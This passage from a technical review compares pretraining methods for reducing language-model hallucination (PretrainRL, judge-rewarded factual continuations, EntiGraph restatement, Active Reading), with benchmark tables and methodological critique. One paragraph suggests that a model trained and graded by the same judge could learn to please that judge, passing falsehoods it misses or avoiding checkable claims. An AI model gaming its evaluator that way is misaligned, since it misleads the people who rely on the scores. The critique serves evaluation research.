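Training on pairs alone lowered accuracy, as the worked example suggests. Combining the loss terms gave the best result for every model, and the Qwen models gained 8 to 10 points over the next-word loss alone. The much larger gain for Llama3-8B is measured against a control that did worse than the original model, so it probably exaggerates the benefit.

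The choice of false answers also matters. When the researchers took them from the most popular answers in the dataset instead of the model's own predictions, Qwen3-4B reached only 24.8%, less than with the next-word loss alone. Developers evidently need to know which errors a model makes in order to correct them.

Liu and colleagues appear to have trained and tested on the same PopQA questions. If so, the experiment shows that the method can teach a model a list of facts, but not that the model makes fewer false statements about other facts. Accuracy also doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Qwen3-4B still gave no correct answer to 62% of the questions, and nothing in the training encouraged it to abstain on those.

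The evidence that models have already partly stored the missing facts is also weak. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, a model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-33}$. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of latent memory, but a model could form that answer by adding "Province" to the name in the question.

Qwen3-4B fell from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH's difficult reasoning tasks and from 83.6% to 81.0% on GSM8K, although it gained almost 3 points on MATH. The paper nonetheless reports no noticeable decline in general ability.

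### Rewarding factual continuations

PretrainRL needs a list of questions with known answers. The method in the first part of *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* instead works on ordinary documents. Tan and colleagues tested it separately from the method in the second part, which trains on inserted thoughts.

The researchers took a Llama 2 base model with 1.4 billion parameters and had it write 16 continuations of a passage, each 128 tokens long. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, checked each continuation for hallucinations against the original text and its general knowledge. A continuation earned 1 point if it contained no hallucination, 0.5 if it possibly contained one and 0 if it definitely did. The judge also compared the continuations with each other for overall quality, and the researchers added the result to the reward. Training then made the best continuation more probable and the worst less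 probable, using the same kind of paired loss as PretrainRL.

Suppose a passage goes on to give the date of birth of someone the model doesn't know about. Next-word training raises the probability of that date and leaves the model to guess in similar passages. Under this reward, a continuation that invents a date contradicts the original passage and should earn nothing for factuality, while one that moves on to the person's career can earn the full point. The model can therefore learn to leave out facts it doesn't know.

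The researchers tested the model on new passages from SlimPajama, the web collection they used for training, and on three established benchmarks: TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FActScore, in which the model writes short biographies. For the raw-text control, they continued ordinary training on SlimPajama.

| Test | Untouched model | Raw-text control | Rewarded model | Graded by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
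| SlimPajama continuations | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 | Yes |
| FActScore | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 | Yes |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 | Yes |
| HaluEval, questions | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 | Yes |
| HaluEval, summaries | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 | Yes |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 | No |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 | No |
| Weighted average | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 | |

The paper reports a 36.2% relative improvement in factuality over standard pretraining. That figure compares a score of 57.6 with the original model's 42.3. Compared with the control, which had further standard pretraining and scored 44.0, the improvement is about 31%.

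The average mixes accuracies with scores from pairwise comparisons, so neither percentage means that the model made a third fewer false statements. On FActScore, the unmodified model gets 50.0 because the judge compares it with itself, and its HaluEval scores suggest that HaluEval was scored the same way.

A larger problem is that gpt-oss-120b both rewarded the model in training and graded five of the seven tests, using the same instructions for the SlimPajama passages. Training could have taught the model to write text that this judge accepts, including any falsehoods the judge tends to miss. A model could also score well by making fewer specific claims, since the judge was told to ignore text that is merely off-topic and a continuation with no checkable facts contains nothing false. The quality score may have limited such evasions, but the results don't include a count of the facts stated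 in the continuations.

On TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, the rewarded model beat the control by 6.2 points on MC1, or about 51 of the 817 questions, and by 7.0 points on MC2. Both versions use the probabilities that a model gives to fixed options, so the gains can't come from finishing more answers, as they might have in the Thoughts of Words experiment. The gains are still modest, and the rewarded model did only a little better than chance on MC1. TruthfulQA also has few questions about obscure facts.

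The rewarded model also did better on a set of standard tests, averaging 50.5% compared with 46.8% for the control. Training with a reward for safety did not produce the same improvement in factuality, so the reward has to include factuality explicitly. All these factuality results come from continual pretraining, as the researchers trained models from scratch only in their safety experiments.

### Restating facts in many ways

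A model can read a fact several times and still fail to store it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) write in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model needs to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it from raw text. Their method, EntiGraph, generates those forms from a small collection of documents.

The source texts were 265 articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote passages about how pairs and groups of three were related. Its prompt always included the source text. For an article on dentistry, for example, it wrote a passage about fluoride and tooth enamel. The generated passages came to 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as in the originals.

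Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this text and tested it on four-option questions about the books without giving it the books. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original books instead lowered it slightly, to 38.2%. Without either kind of training, the model reached 60.4% when a search program supplied relevant passages from the books, so training on restatements gave about 80% of the accuracy gain from search.

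They also had models summarise the books from memory, and GPT-4 checked each claim against the source. When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original books added many false claims and few important true ones, while the model trained with EntiGraph added more true claims and only a few false ones. In the 2024 version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report that the EntiGraph model also made fewer false claims than a model trained on ordinary paraphrases. This evidence is useful because the models wrote freely and the check counted false statements, but the test covered only the books used in training.

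Distillation doesn't explain most of the gain. With a much weaker annotator, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy started lower but rose at the same rate as with the stronger annotator when the amount of text increased. The annotator also introduced few errors. In a sample of 150 sentences, about half were subjective, and nearly all the others were true. The researchers warn that harder material, such as research papers, might lead to more fabrication.

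The mathematical model of EntiGraph treats a text as a network whose links are stated relationships. Writing about two things can add a direct link only if a chain of existing links already connects them. If one document says that a composer studied with a teacher and another says that the teacher worked only in Prague, a new passage could connect the composer with Prague. In the model, accuracy levels off once the text has made all such connections explicit. Restatement can help a language model store and connect stated facts, but it can't supply a birthday that no document mentions.

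### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model read a document and propose its own ways to study it, such as making a timeline, linking new facts to familiar ones or writing quiz questions. The model then used each strategy to write new training text. In one version, the researchers told the model to prepare for a trivia competition.

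They tested the method on 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They trained each version of Llama 3.1 8B on text derived from the relevant articles, and each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, trivia version | 66.3% |
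| None, but with the articles in the prompt | 65.9% |

The trained model did as well from memory as the original model did when given the articles. Active Reading's advantage over question-and-answer text can't come from covering more of the answers, because the question-and-answer text contained slightly more of them. The researchers think Active Reading did better because its text was more varied. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on text it had written itself, but only 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model.

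Adding up to 15 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training data substantially reduced the model's accuracy on the original questions. Some wrong answers were plausible mix-ups. Asked who had received a certain engineering award in 2010, one version of the model answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. Updating the parameters faster and including a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored the lost accuracy.

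With these changes, Lin and colleagues applied Active Reading to 6 million Wikipedia articles. They generated a trillion tokens, mixed them with a trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained on the mixture four times. The resulting model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5% of the full SimpleQA test correctly, up from 7.3%. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%. The gain on TriviaQA, which has more ordinary questions, was smaller, from 64.3% to 68.5%.

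These are large improvements in recall, but Lin and colleagues report only the share of questions answered correctly. If WikiExpert attempted every SimpleQA question, more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. It could recall three times as many obscure facts as before and still make up an answer whenever it couldn't recall the right one.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main target | Extra cost | Best evidence on factual errors |
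|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" token | Guessing when a fact is missing | Continual pretraining with a changed loss | Far fewer wrong answers on five tests, with abstentions counted separately |
| PretrainRL | False answers that a model prefers | A list of known facts and a search for the model's errors | Higher accuracy, apparently on questions used in training |
| Self-improving pretraining | False statements in free text | 16 continuations per passage and many judgements by a large model | Gains of 6 to 7 points on TruthfulQA |
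| Restatement | Facts that a model has read but not stored | Hundreds of times as much text, or 8 trillion training tokens for WikiExpert | Large gains in recall and fewer false claims in summaries |

The "I don't know" token is the hardest baseline for word-level annotation to match because it reduced wrong answers without an annotator model. The two methods would have to be compared on tests that count abstentions, and Thoughts of Words includes no such tests. For factual recall, annotation should be compared with restatement. The explanatory notes of Que and colleagues added half a point on Chinese SimpleQA, whereas WikiExpert, which used restatement, gained 16 points on SimpleQA. The two experiments differ greatly in scale and subject matter, but a developer who wants to improve a model's factual recall currently has much better reason to restate facts than to explain them.

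The evidence for annotation is stronger on TruthfulQA. Four of the five models in the 2024 Thoughts of Words experiment scored 5.6 to 13.3 points higher than their controls, gains at least as large as that of the model rewarded for factual continuations. However, some of those gains may be due to unfinished answers from the controls, and both models in the later test ended below their starting scores.

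Restatement and the "I don't know" token could also be combined, since restatement adds knowledge and the token discourages guessing about facts the model still lacks. The order would probably matter, because the token's training signal depends on the model's knowledge at the time. A model that learned to abstain first might keep answering "I don't know" about facts it later learned from restatements.
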